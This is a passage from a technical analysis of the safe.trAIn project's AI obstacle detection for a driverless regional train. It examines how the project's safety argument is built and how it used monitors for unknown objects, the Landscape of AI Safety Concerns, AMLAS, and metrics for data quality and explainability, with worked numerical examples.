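These are good results for a method that was not trained on the target domain. On RoadAnomaly, RbA, a competing method trained with examples of unknown objects, had a higher average precision (85%) but also a higher false-positive rate (6.9%). The outlines make a large difference, so the method could miss an obstacle that CutLER fails to outline.

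The figures are hard to translate into railway terms. They count pixels, and a few large objects can contribute most of the pixels, so a system that finds 95% of them can still miss many small obstacles. The test sets are also small, with 100 images in RoadAnomaly and 30 in Fishyscapes Static. The images were chosen because they contain unknown objects, so they give little idea of how often PROWL would stop a train on an empty line.

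No public railway dataset contained images of real unknown objects, so the researchers digitally inserted objects into RailSem19 pictures, including the dinosaur of the paper's title. In safe.trAIn they also used recordings from the HVLE site. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues write that PROWL reliably marked obstacles there, and show a person, a car and a shopping trolley as examples, but they give no detection rate.

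The person in these examples is surprising, since people belong to the ODD. The report attributes this to the test site's use of dummies, which often did not resemble the real people and objects in the prototypes. Zeller describes a related effect, in which PROWL marks a person in an unusual pose as unknown because important features are hidden. Either mistake is harmless if the train brakes for unknown objects. However, tests with dummies can make a monitor for unknown objects look better than it would be with real people.

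PROWL has a different weakness with familiar objects. If the person detector misses an ordinary pedestrian, PROWL may match the pedestrian to its own "person" prototype and raise no alarm, because it flags only unknown objects. The system would have to compare PROWL's classes with the detector's output to notice the miss. Even then, the two would share a camera, and possibly a foundation model if PROWL had to back up the large-obstacle detector.

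In its final report on safe.trAIn, a University of Magdeburg team led by Frank Ortmeier describes another approach, which combines a neural network with logical rules. For example, a rule might state that a signal has a mast and stands beside the track. If the network reports a signal floating above the rails, the contradiction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The team also developed an algorithm that extracts rules from training data, and a version with weighted rules, in which breaking one makes the input more suspicious but is not conclusive. The approach is attractive for a safety case because an assessor can read the rules and add missing ones.

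### Why uncertainty and drift remained open

Accounts of how the project dealt with uncertainty seem to conflict. Meller and colleagues describe a core principle of the architecture: each detector should estimate its uncertainty and pass the estimate on to the fusion. Zeller describes this as "partially implemented". Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address uncertainty.

High-level fusion does calculate with uncertainties, but Zeller and Schnitzer are probably describing something different. They ask for evidence that development has sufficiently reduced every kind of uncertainty and that a reliable monitor tracks it in operation. They distinguish three kinds. Domain uncertainty arises when conditions differ from those the developers planned for. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a blurred image, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what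 the model has learned.

The confidence values a detector passes on are of little use if they are wrong. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects with a confidence of 90% each. If about 900 are real, its confidence is well calibrated. If only 700 are real, the Kalman filter and Dempster–Shafer combination will be working from confidence values that are too high, even if their calculations are correct. The Magdeburg team worked on calibration and proposed fallback paths that would take over when a prediction was too uncertain. These paths were only proposed, so they do not meet Zeller and Schnitzer's requirement for a monitor.

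Data drift is a change in the input over time, for example because trees grow beside the line or a camera lens ages. In concept drift, the right answer changes, for example if an operator decides that trains must stop for animals they used to ignore. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that problems such as concept drift may appear only after a system enters service. safe.trAIn's prototype never entered service, so the partners could not observe drift or test a monitor for it over years of operation.

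A train in service also doesn't know which obstacles it has missed, and collision statistics are too insensitive to reveal a rising miss rate.

PROWL might help to identify small, continuous changes in the surroundings, as Weiß, Drabek and colleagues suggest, but the rescaling in its formula can hide them. If every similarity in an image falls by 0.1 from one year to the next, the unfamiliarity values stay exactly the same. A drift monitor would therefore need the similarities from before the rescaling. The railway could also record how often camera and lidar disagree, since a rising rate would suggest that one of them was getting worse.

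### Redundancy on paper and in the prototype

Meller and colleagues write that the architecture combines detection paths with and without AI. Röhrig of TÜV Rheinland agrees that dissimilar paths can be useful, but reports that safe.trAIn considered the concept and did not implement it.

Meller and colleagues' list of the prototype's components supports Röhrig. It includes learned detectors for the track, persons and large objects, as well as several approaches to fusion, but no conventional lidar detector, although one appears in Zeller's block diagram. The 150% model may explain the mismatch, because the architecture can include components that were not in the system the partners built and tested. If the prototype lacked the conventional path, it lacked the channel least likely to share the neural networks' weaknesses.

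Röhrig also finds it unclear whether the combined components perform better than the individual ones, and suggests more detailed analyses. In a simple experiment, testers would run the camera path, the lidar path and the combined system on the same scenes and record which obstacles each one misses. Other rail projects propose statistical tests for whether such misses are independent. If the camera and the lidar each missed 100 of 1,000 obstacles, the most important result would be how many obstacles both missed.

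Redundancy also can't make up for a very weak detector. If one channel misses 50% of obstacles, an independent second channel must miss no more than 2% for the pair to reach the 1% target. According to Röhrig, the first tests showed that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use.

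## How the safety argument is built

The target for obstacle detection is SIL 2 and a miss rate of at most 1%, regardless of the technology used. The developers of safe.trAIn's neural networks used other measures, and it is often unclear how these relate to the miss rate.

For the track detector, a suitable measure is intersection over union (IoU). It compares the pixels that the network marks as track with those in the label:

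IoU = pixels marked in both / pixels marked in at least one

If the label covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 9,500 of them plus 500 others, the IoU is 9,500/10,500, or about 90%. Whether this is good enough for SIL 2 depends on which pixels are wrong. If a camera sees straight, level track from 20 to 600 metres ahead, the part beyond 300 metres makes up only about 0.3% of the track's pixels. A network that missed this part could still have an IoU of 99.7%. But the system could not tell from the camera alone whether a person 400 metres away was on the track or beside it, and at 100 km/h the train may need 480 metres to stop.

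*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) attributes such problems to a "semantic gap" between what developers intend a system to do and what they have specified. One cause is that nobody knows how detailed a description of the surroundings has to be. Tests alone would need an impractically large number of samples, so safe.trAIn combined several kinds of evidence.

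### The five pillars

The project's strategy for the safety case has five pillars. The last column of the table gives an obvious limit of each.

| Pillar | Content | What it can't show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted processes | Development steps suited to perception, including work on the operational design domain (ODD) and known weaknesses of AI | That the finished detector finds people |
| Analysis of redundancy | Different sensors and algorithms that compensate for each other's faults | That the tests contain the right scenes |
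| Understanding of causes | Evidence that the system gives the right results for the right reasons | How often the results are wrong |
| Testing | Tests on real and simulated data, with a criterion for sufficient coverage | What happens in situations nobody thought of |
| Monitoring in operation | Checks while the train runs, for example for unfamiliar objects | That the detector was good enough at the start |

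The third pillar, explaining the system's behaviour, is the least familiar in railway engineering. An explanation could reveal, for example, that a network responds to orange vests instead of people, even if it does well in every test with track workers. Zeller concedes that nobody can fully explain the whole chain from sensor to decision, so the project works component by component. Engineers make each component's inputs and outputs observable, in proportion to its influence on safety. They then apply explanation methods where possible and meaningful. Finally, a railway expert examines the behaviour in detail with help from a perception expert.

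### Can one pillar make up for another?

According to Zeller, the safety validation depends on the balance between the pillars and on how they compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, because a learned component's behaviour is uncertain, it needs stricter monitoring in operation than a conventional system. The idea is plausible, but neither Zeller nor Meller and colleagues give a rule for how much monitoring is needed to compensate for a given level of uncertainty.

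Redundancy and monitoring can lower the miss rate because they can catch a miss while the train is running. Testing and explanation only show how good the detector is, unless the developers use the results to improve it. For example, if tests show that a detector misses 3% of obstacles, better documentation will not reduce this to 1%.

A monitor could do so if it caught at least two thirds of the misses in time. The developers would have to show this on actual misses, and a test with 1,000 obstacles would produce only about 30. If the monitor caught 24 of them, its estimated success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 64% (at 95% confidence), just below the required two thirds. The monitor also has to catch the kinds of obstacle that the detector actually misses. PROWL, the project's monitor for unknown objects, may not react when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian.

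If the developers don't know enough about the system, rather than the system performing poorly, an understanding of how it works can replace some testing. For example, a lidar works in the dark, so they might justify fewer night tests for it than for the camera.

All five pillars also depend on the same description of the operating conditions. If that description leaves out people lying between the rails, then the training data, the test scenarios and the expert review will probably leave them out too. The pillars would then all have the same gap and would not compensate for one another.

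Thomas and Conrad recommend attaching an explicit uncertainty to each argument and using these to judge how much confidence the combined argument deserves. Developers could then also see where further work would help most. They expect individual learned components to reach only basic integrity or perhaps a low SIL, so the architecture has to provide the remaining integrity. If they are right, good processes can't replace redundancy at SIL 2. This is awkward for safe.trAIn because, as Röhrig reports, the project did not implement its concept of dissimilar paths.

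### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

The first pillar contains the most detailed part of the argument, a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. An AI safety concern is a weakness specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as wrong labels in the training data. The project partners collected 22 of them, mainly from earlier research. They reasoned that railways already know how to assure conventional systems, so a developer can assure a system that uses AI by also controlling all the AI-specific weaknesses.

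Schnitzer and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Identify the concerns that apply. A project without synthetic data, for instance, can drop the concern about synthetic data.
2. Break each concern down for the use case. "Lack of robustness" is too general to measure. For the track detector it becomes a list of conditions, including sensor noise, poor light, dirt on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track.
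3. Set verifiable requirements, which the evidence either fulfils or does not. One could be a minimum IoU in each of these conditions. Where numbers don't fit, the requirement can be that a certain number of independent experts approve a design choice.
4. Apply metrics and mitigation measures over the AI life cycle, and repeat this until the evidence fulfils the requirements.

The developers can record the result in a table with columns for the concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, method and component. Someone preparing data can filter it for the data-preparation stage, and a concern with no method is easy to spot.

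The second step can also remove a problem from the argument. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks, such as patterns designed to fool the network, because the risk analysis rated them very unlikely and researchers disagree on whether hardening a network against them helps. Meller and colleagues, however, say AI needs to resist attacks in this setting. The method allows the exclusion if a qualified team approves a written justification, so an assessor should read the exclusions as carefully as the test results.

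### An example: inaccurate data labels

Developers use labels both to train a network and to test it, so labelling errors can affect both. Suppose the test scenes contain 1,000 people, and the annotators overlook 20 who are far away. The detector misses the same 20 and 8 others. Its measured recall is 972/980, or 99.2%, which meets the target, but its true recall is 972/1,000, or 97.2%.

The project drew its arguments for learned components in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language for safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the method for dividing it into smaller claims, and a solution is the evidence at the end of a branch. The diagram can also show the context, assumptions and justifications on which a claim depends.

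Schnitzer and colleagues work through the label concern for the track detector. Written as an outline, the GSN tree would look roughly like this:

- Goal 1: Inaccurate labels do not make the track detector unsafe.
  - Context: A label marks every pixel as track or not track.
  - Strategy: Argue from the labelling process, the effect of errors and automatic checks.
  - Goal 1.1: The labelling process ensures accurate labels.
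    - Requirement: The process follows quality guidelines. Solution: the guidelines and process documents.
    - Requirement: The annotators know the guidelines. Solution: results of a knowledge test.
  - Goal 1.2: The developers have measured the accuracy of the labels and its effect on performance.
    - Requirement: Inspectors review more than x% of the labels. Solution: an inspection report.
    - Requirement: Label errors change performance by no more than ε. Solution: a sensitivity analysis.
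  - Goal 1.3: Automatic checks find inaccurate labels, and the developers resolve them.
    - Requirement: Annotators correct or remove every image that scores below a threshold. Solution: the check's results and a record of the corrections.

The guidelines in Goal 1.1 must specify, for example, whether "track" means only the metal rails or also everything between them. If the rails cover 2,000 pixels and the whole track 10,000, two careful annotators who understand the word differently will produce labels with an IoU of only 20%.

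Such a misunderstanding is worse than occasional slips. Neural networks can learn quite well despite random label errors, but systematic errors are more likely to teach them a wrong pattern. Nobody can yet predict the exact effect, which is why Goal 1.2 includes an experiment. The developers train the same kind of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with labels that they have deliberately damaged. They then test both on separate images with accurate labels:

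|performance with accurate labels − performance with damaged labels| ≤ ε

If the IoUs are 90% and 88% and ε is 3 percentage points, the evidence meets the requirement. The result applies to the detector on the train only if the developers trained it in the same way, with the same architecture and initial weights. Otherwise the difference could have another cause.

For Goal 1.3, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to estimate which labels are probably wrong. How well this works depends on the model. If the model also fails to detect distant track, the technique may not flag labels that omit that track.

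Schnitzer and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method. It gives no values for x, ε or the threshold, and they don't claim that this evidence would be enough. Meller and colleagues report that Siemens developed a real labelling process with manual and automatic checks, which Siemens Mobility also uses outside the project. Meller and colleagues describe thorough manual inspection of all labelling, while Schnitzer and colleagues consider a sample more practical. The safety case would have to state which approach the developers took, since inspecting a 10% sample of 50,000 images leaves 45,000 without manual inspection.

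### The status of the 22 concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer report how far the project got with each concern. The table groups the concerns by their main type of evidence, although some need more than one type.

| Status | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements or tests can deal with it (9) | AI-related hardware issues; discriminative data bias; inaccurate data labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting; over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness; operational data issues |
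| Documents, reviews or established processes can deal with it (8) | Inadequate specification of the ODD; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices; integration issues |
| Not demonstrated (4) | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |
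| Declared irrelevant (1) | Concept drift |

The first two rows are weaker than they look because Zeller and Schnitzer mostly write that a concern "can be mitigated", meaning that a suitable method exists, not that the detector passed. For example, they suggest addressing operational data issues with test tracks or a "shadow mode", in which the detector runs during normal service without controlling the train.

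For synthetic data, the project had a theoretical argument but could not demonstrate that the difference from real data was harmless. It did not address uncertainty, and nobody applied the known methods for detecting data drift to this use case. Corner cases are rare combinations of conditions, such as a child in a costume at dusk. Developers would first need a way to find the corner cases within the operational design domain, then evidence that the detector handles them. In operation, they would also need a reliable monitor for scenes unlike the training data.

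The four open concerns could easily determine whether the detector meets its target. If it misses 0.5% of obstacles in ordinary situations but 50% in corner cases, and corner cases make up 2% of encounters, its overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.5%. Having methods for 17 of the 22 concerns therefore doesn't make the argument 77% complete.

### Is concept drift irrelevant?

Zeller and Schnitzer exclude concept drift, in which the correct output for the same input changes over time, because they assume that the obstacles will not change significantly. They write, for example, that a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train.

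This is convincing for the detection of people, because what counts as a person doesn't change. People's appearance can change, through new fashions or new kinds of vehicles they ride across the track, but this is data drift, which the project treats as a separate concern.

It is less convincing for other obstacles, because what counts as dangerous depends partly on rules and on the train. An operator might add deer to the list of animals that trains must stop for, and a lighter train might have to stop for branches that a heavier one could push aside.

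The architecture limits the problem because it separates detecting an object from deciding how to respond. If the detector already reports deer, the operator only has to change a list. But if the annotators labelled deer as background, the network may have learned to ignore them and will need retraining. It would be safer to treat the absence of concept drift as an assumption in the GSN diagram and to review it whenever the operator changes its rules or vehicles.

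### Does dealing with every concern make the detector safe?

The argument for a learned component depends mainly on the inference that its AI is safe enough if the developers have dealt with every listed concern. But Schnitzer and colleagues caution that the method offers no universal guarantee and no estimate of the probability of harm, and they write that it should be one part of a larger safety case.

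The list may be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge this and recommend adding concerns when a use case reveals them. They compare the list with established methods of identifying hazards, which can't guarantee completeness either. The comparison is fair, but railways have had well over a century to correct their hazard lists after accidents. Faults in the training tools, which the list doesn't mention, are a likely 23rd concern. TÜV NORD considers tools much more important here than in conventional development, because the detector's behaviour comes out of the training process and tool faults are harder to notice.

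Breaking a goal into sub-goals can also lose part of the original goal. Suppose that, under the labelling guidelines, annotators skip anyone less than 20 pixels tall. The annotators know the guidelines, the inspectors find no deviations, and the automatic check raises no alarm. The evidence could then meet every requirement even though the most distant people have no labels.

The thresholds rest on expert judgement because a concern's effect on the whole system is often unclear. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for every metric could create false confidence. They want safety, AI and railway experts to discuss the evidence and document their reasons. This is sensible, but an assessor must still be able to follow those reasons. Röhrig found the project's choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds not yet convincing, possibly because resources and data were limited.

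Developers could better justify a threshold by deriving it from the 1% target. They could damage an increasing share of the labels, retraining the detectors at each step and measuring how many obstacles the whole system misses. If the miss rate stayed near 0.6% with 5% of the labels damaged but rose to 1.5% with 10%, they would have a reason to set the limit at 5%. Each step would require new training and thousands of test encounters, so this is probably practical only for the most important concerns.

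Small effects can also add up. If 20 weaknesses each cause the detector to miss a different 0.1% of obstacles, each looks negligible, but together they make it miss 2%. Engineers often divide a permitted hardware failure rate among the parts of a system, but the Landscape doesn't divide the 1% among the concerns, and it is hard to see how anyone could with present knowledge.

Nobody can calculate a detector's failure rate from the list of 22 concerns, just as nobody can calculate the failure rate of conventional software from its coding rules. The list is most persuasive as a check on whether the test results deserve trust. Meller and colleagues describe a validation report on the whole system's precision (the share of reported obstacles that are real) and recall, and separate reports on how the learned components deal with the concerns. The system tests provide the number to compare with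 the 1% target, while the work on labels, data splitting and corner cases helps to show whether that number will hold in service. The tests are still necessary because a detector could miss 5% of obstacles even if its developers had dealt with all 22 concerns, and nothing else would reveal this.

### AMLAS, an argument by life-cycle stage

The best-known alternative is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version at the University of York in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and goes through six stages. Each stage has a GSN pattern with blanks that developers fill in for their own system. The table applies the stages to an obstacle detector and shows roughly where the Landscape's concerns would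 fit.

| AMLAS stage | Question for the obstacle detector | Related concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What is its role in the train, and where will the train run? | ODD |
| 2. Requirements | What must the model achieve for the train to meet its safety target? | Performance requirements |
| 3. Data | Do the data represent these requirements? | Sources, understanding, bias, labels, representation, splitting, synthetic data |
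| 4. Learning | Did the developers choose and train the model suitably? | Design choices, over- and underfitting |
| 5. Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on new data? | Explainability, corner cases, robustness, uncertainty |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still do so on the train? | Hardware, integration, operational data, both kinds of drift |

Documentation and transparency apply to every stage. Developers may also need to return to earlier stages. If the model fails at dusk during verification, for example, they may have to revise the robustness requirements from stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3.

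Schnitzer and colleagues point out that AMLAS is generic because it doesn't assume particular weaknesses of AI. A developer who reaches the data stage has to know from elsewhere that synthetic images can be misleading, whereas the Landscape lists this problem.

AMLAS can also produce a very large argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking in cars, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. Zeller and Schnitzer object that the argument is huge even for this narrow use case, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough. The same doubt applies to their own list, and a full Landscape table for a system with many learned components would also be long.

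AMLAS has a clear advantage over the Landscape in stage 2, where Paterson and colleagues require developers to translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model and show that the two are equivalent. For the track detector, this would mean showing how accurately it must locate the rails at 300 or 600 metres for the train to miss no more than 1% of obstacles. The Landscape covers this under "inadequate planning of performance requirements", for which Zeller and Schnitzer accept documents and reviews as evidence. Neither supplies the numbers, but developers following stage 2 of AMLAS would find out if their IoU threshold ignored the distant track.

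Developers can use AMLAS and the Landscape together. safe.trAIn based part of its development process on AMLAS, and could have used the second stage of AMLAS to derive the thresholds that the Landscape leaves to experts.

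## Evidence about the data and the trained models

The safe.trAIn partners identified and implemented 20 metrics to provide the measurements that the safety argument requires. Meller and colleagues sort them into four groups. One metric appears in two groups, so the group sizes below add up to 21.

| Group | Number | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 7 | Speed of the sensor fusion and number of objects it finds; other fusion metrics; overlap with the labels for each class; detection of unknown objects; analysis of a network with QI² |
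| Robustness | 4 | Effect of altered images on the results; groups of people whom the detector finds less often |
| Explainability | 7 | ECS; analysis of a network with QI²; concepts the network has learned; saliency maps; bias; two methods for inspecting images and results by eye |
| Data quality | 3 | Combinations of conditions in the data; QI² for datasets; a condensed version of QI² |

The partners wrote a fact sheet for each of the 20 metrics, covering how it works, its limits and the AI safety concerns it addresses. Most of the metrics help an assessor judge whether the data were suitable and whether a network responds to the right things, but none directly measures the safety of the train.

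### Training data and labels

The partners trained their detectors on OSDaR23 and on recordings from earlier Siemens research, such as work with the Advanced TrainLab, a test train. OSDaR23 is a public dataset of 45 short sequences recorded in Hamburg in September 2021 with cameras, lidars and a radar. It has about 204,000 labels in 20 classes. September recordings from Hamburg can't include snow, so a line with hard winters needs other sources. A newer open dataset, RailGoerl24, has about 12,000 camera images from a test centre in Görlitz and some 33,500 boxes around people, but no labels for other objects.

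For testing, Siemens Mobility recorded approaches to dummies and other obstacles on the HVLE freight railway's site in Berlin. It labelled the recordings with Siemens AG and SETLabs, following a shared concept that included manual and automatic checks. In *safe.trAIn – sichere Ki am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the Düsseldorf university of applied sciences, Geerkens and Sieberichs (2025) write that labelled driving data were limited and delayed, which made it harder to check data quality thoroughly.

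Weiß, Drabek and colleagues add that the HVLE data available to them contained only two people. They considered this too little variety for testing a person detector, so they used the public RailSem19 images instead. Thousands of images of the same two adults would not show whether a detector finds children or people in wheelchairs.

They also found that the labels and the detector used different styles of box, which systematically produced false alarms in the statistics even when the annotators were careful. Suppose a person is half hidden behind a signal cabinet. If the label covers only the visible half and the detector outlines the whole body, the two boxes overlap by 50%. A test that requires more overlap will count a missed person and a false alarm, although the detector found the person.

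One of the data-quality metrics, k-projection coverage, deals with missing combinations of conditions. Nobody can collect every combination, so the metric considers only k conditions at a time. With 20 conditions of four values each and k = 2, there are 190 pairs of conditions with 16 combinations each, or 3,040 in total, and a single image covers 190 of them. A team can realistically aim for all 3,040, but the data could then include children at night, children in rain and rain at night without including a child on a rainy night.

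### ECS: comparing pairs of data points

The Düsseldorf university and Siemens Mobility developed two more general methods for checking data, ECS and QI². Both belong to QUEEN, a quality-assurance method for neural networks from the late 1990s.

ECS stands for equivalence class sets. It compares every data point with every other and asks whether the two are close in their input, such as the image, and in their output, such as the label. Every pair falls into one of four sets:

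| Set | Input | Output | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | Close | Close | An ordinary case with consistent labels |
| EU | Close | Far apart | A possible labelling error or a difficult boundary |
| UE | Far apart | Close | Different-looking examples of the same thing |
| UU | Far apart | Far apart | Usually uncritical |

A small example has five image sections, each described only by its height divided by its width. Two sections count as close if their ratios differ by less than 0.5.

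| Section | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | Person |
| B | 3.1 | Person |
| C | 3.2 | Background |
| D | 1.0 | Background |
| E | 1.1 | Background |

The five sections form ten pairs. AB and DE are in EE because their members look similar and have the same label. CD and CE are in UE, and the four pairs that combine A or B with D or E are in UU. The other two, AC and BC, are in EU. Both contain section C, so that is the section to check. If it shows a person and the annotator corrects the label, AC and BC move to EE and EU is empty.

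C might also be a signal post, which can have the same proportions as a person. The label would then be right and the description wrong, because one ratio can't distinguish people from posts. ECS finds the conflict, but someone still has to look at the image to tell whether the label or the description is wrong.

The method can also reveal gaps in the data. If only one image shows a person lying between the rails, that image will have hardly any close neighbours. Developers can turn such findings into requirements, such as a minimum number of examples per group or a maximum number of outliers. The sets themselves are hard to read, so the tool plots how many pairs lie within each distance. Even modest datasets need this plot, since 10,000 data points form about 50 million pairs.

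Meller and colleagues consider it a major advantage that ECS works on the original values, without first compressing the data and losing information. For camera images, this also has drawbacks. At 600 metres, an adult might cover 17 by 5 pixels, which is 0.004% of a two-megapixel image. Pictures of the track with and without this person have almost identical original values but need different labels, so ECS would put the pair in EU even if both labels were perfect. Conversely, two pictures of the same person could be far apart because the camera moved slightly. What the method finds therefore depends largely on the distance measure, which users have to choose for each task.

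### QI²: where the task is complex

QI², the integrated quality indicator, measures how complex the relation between input and output is. It can describe a dataset as a whole, but it is more useful for examining local regions of the data. Local complexity is low where similar inputs have similar outputs and high where a small change in the input changes the output abruptly.

In a set of handwritten digits, for example, most pictures of a 0 have other 0s as neighbours, so the label stays the same from one neighbour to the next. Between the 4s and the 9s, closing a small gap at the top of the digit can change the right answer. The QI² plots show such class boundaries as steep rises and sudden drops. A single mislabelled 0 would also stand out, because complexity would rise in the middle of an otherwise uniform group.

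The developers demonstrated QI² on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to Meller and colleagues, it identified uniform groups of digits, data points outside the expected distribution, and simple subgroups that developers might treat separately. This shows that the method can work, but MNIST images are very different from railway images. Each is 28 by 28 pixels and contains one centred digit on a plain background. A full-HD camera image has more than 2,600 times as many pixels, and a person the system must detect may occupy only a few dozen of them.

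Siemens Mobility also designed a condensed version, Regional Max SHLQI², which reduces the local complexity of a dataset to a single curve. Developers could compare the curves for real and simulated images, which would be useful because the project could not demonstrate that the difference between its synthetic and real data was harmless. Similar curves would be only a first indication, because two datasets can be equally complex and still show different things.

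The Düsseldorf team also combined QI² with techniques for explaining neural networks. It considered using QI² to monitor a detector in operation but dropped the idea for lack of resources.

### Saliency maps: which pixels matter

The partners had very few metrics for explainability at the start of the project, so Weiß, Drabek and colleagues compared four candidate methods, which the partners rated in an anonymous survey. Two produce heatmaps, one estimates how much each feature contributes to a result, and one replaces or describes the network with decision rules. All four had considerable drawbacks. For example, the heatmaps explain only one image at a time, and the decision rules don't scale well to complex networks.

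The project also used saliency maps, a kind of heatmap that shows how strongly each pixel influences a network's result. For the track detector, Zeller asks what portion of the network's "attention" goes to the track. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image.
2. Keep only the pixels above a chosen threshold.
3. Compare these pixels with the labelled track by intersection over union (IoU).

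Suppose the labelled track has 10,000 pixels, and 8,000 pixels exceed the threshold, 6,000 of them on the track. The IoU is 6,000/12,000, or 50%. With a lower threshold, 12,000 pixels might exceed it, 8,000 of them on the track, and the IoU rises to 8,000/14,000, or 57%. But the share of influential pixels that are on the track, which is closer to what Zeller asks about, falls from 75% to 67%. The IoU therefore depends on the threshold and doesn't quite answer Zeller's question.

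It is also unclear what the score should be. A network that uses the overhead-line masts to work out where the distant track goes would get a low score, though a driver might do the same. A high score shows that the network relies on the track in the image, but the detector can still place the edges of the track wrongly.

Heatmaps without a score depend even more on the reader's interpretation. If the brightest area covers a track worker's upper body, one reviewer may conclude that the network has recognised a person and another that it has recognised an orange vest. To find out which is right, the developers would have to change the vest's colour in the image and see whether the detector still finds the worker.

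The developers disagree on how much these maps can contribute. Meller and colleagues say the maps play a decisive role in the safety argument and in regulatory compliance. Zeller describes the overlap score as a baseline for future development and something to "spark discussion", a more modest claim that fits the evidence better.

### TCAV: which concepts the network has learned

A heatmap explains one image, but an assessor wants to know how a network behaves in general. TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors, is the only method in the project that Zeller describes as global. It tests whether a concept that people understand, such as "vehicle", plays a part in how the network recognises a class, such as "obstacle". It normally works like this:

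1. The developers collect images that show the concept and a set of other images.
2. They feed both sets into the network and record the numbers that one of its inner layers produces.
3. A simple classifier finds the direction in which the numbers for the concept differ from the others. This direction is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of the class, the developers calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for the class.

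The result is a share:

TCAV score = images for which the class score would rise / all images of the class

If the step raises the "obstacle" score for 160 of 200 obstacle images, the TCAV score for the concept is 0.8.

The partners found that the track detector's network had learned all the basic concepts they tested. They then tested whether it had learned the concepts of a vehicle and a human on the rails. Both were present for the class "obstacle" in one layer, but their scores were identical. Zeller concludes that the network identifies the class from a context the two concepts share. Both sets of concept images presumably showed rails with something on them, so the network may have learned "interrupted rails" and not what a person or a vehicle looks like.

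This explanation is plausible, but it is not the only one. TCAV measures the share of images in which a concept raises the network's score, not the size of the increase. If both concepts raised the network's score in every image, both would get a TCAV score of 1.0, even if the network distinguished them perfectly. The partners could test the background explanation with pictures of people and vehicles away from the track. If the TCAV scores then differed, the shared background probably made them similar before.

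Relying on context may be harmless on ordinary track, where the train should react to anything that interrupts the rails. It would be more worrying at a level crossing, where the road surface already interrupts the view of the rails, or when a person stands beside the track without covering a rail. An ordinary recall figure would not reveal the problem unless the test set included enough of these scenes.

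If a concept is missing, developers can retrain the network with images that contain it, which the partners also tried. Zeller notes that the method needs a lot of computing power, isn't supported by some networks, and lacks clear guidelines for interpreting the scores or setting thresholds.

### Robustness to weather, noise and brightness

The partners tested robustness by artificially altering images. Some changes, such as weather, noise and brightness, affected the whole picture, and others affected individual objects. Comparing a detector's results before and after a change shows how sensitive the detector is to that change. For example, if a detector finds 980 of 1,000 people in the original images and 940 after the developers add fog, its recall falls from 98% to 94%.

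Meller and colleagues describe these tests but give no such figures, so an outsider can't tell how well the detectors performed. Engel and Ortmeier (2025), in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, describe SafAIre, a platform from project partner bridgefield that evaluates models under simulated fault conditions and produces digitally signed reports. They report that the platform assessed safety performance reliably in tests with real data and YOLO v7, a widely used object detector. These tests don't show how well the train's own detectors perform.

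Artificial changes also have to resemble real ones. A detector that passes a test on artificially darkened daytime pictures could still fail at night. Multiplying every brightness value by 0.1 darkens the whole picture, but a real night scene has a bright area in front of the headlights, almost nothing visible beyond it and more noise from the camera sensor.

Geerkens and Sieberichs cite earlier research showing that optical faults, including blur from a windscreen, can considerably reduce how well networks classify and detect objects. Their team built physically realistic models of camera optics to study these effects and examined how calibration drifts over time. The team had also planned a test rig but improved the camera parameters instead.

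Certification is another robustness metric. In machine learning, it usually means a mathematical proof that no change within a certain range, such as any shift in brightness of up to 5%, alters the result for a given image. Such a proof covers infinitely many variants of the image, which no test could do. But it applies only to that image, and no simple mathematical range contains every way rain can fall on a lens.

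### Weaknesses behind an average

A detector may perform well on average and badly for a particular group. Fraunhofer developed a metric called Semantic Performance Discrepancy (SPD) to find such groups automatically:

1. The program cuts every labelled person out of the test images.
2. CLIP, a foundation model that relates pictures to text, compares each cut-out with descriptions of features such as age, gender and clothing, and assigns the ones that fit best.
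3. A search algorithm called SliceLine combines up to four features and looks for groups that the detector finds much less often than average.

SPD might show, for example, that the detector misses 5% of all people but 30% of children in dark clothes. Safety engineers can compare this result directly with the operational design domain (ODD), and developers know which pictures to collect. On a public set of celebrity portraits, some competing methods found groups with a larger drop in performance, but SPD's groups were easier to interpret and act on.

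SPD depends on CLIP's descriptions. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues checked them against human labels and found that they were highly accurate on synthetic images but clearly less accurate on real ones. CLIP identified age and gender fairly well but had difficulty with posture, accessories and clothing details. Such errors can hide a weakness in the detector. Suppose it misses 40% of children and 5% of adults. If 30% of the people CLIP describes as children are adults, the measured miss rate for the group is only 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 30%.

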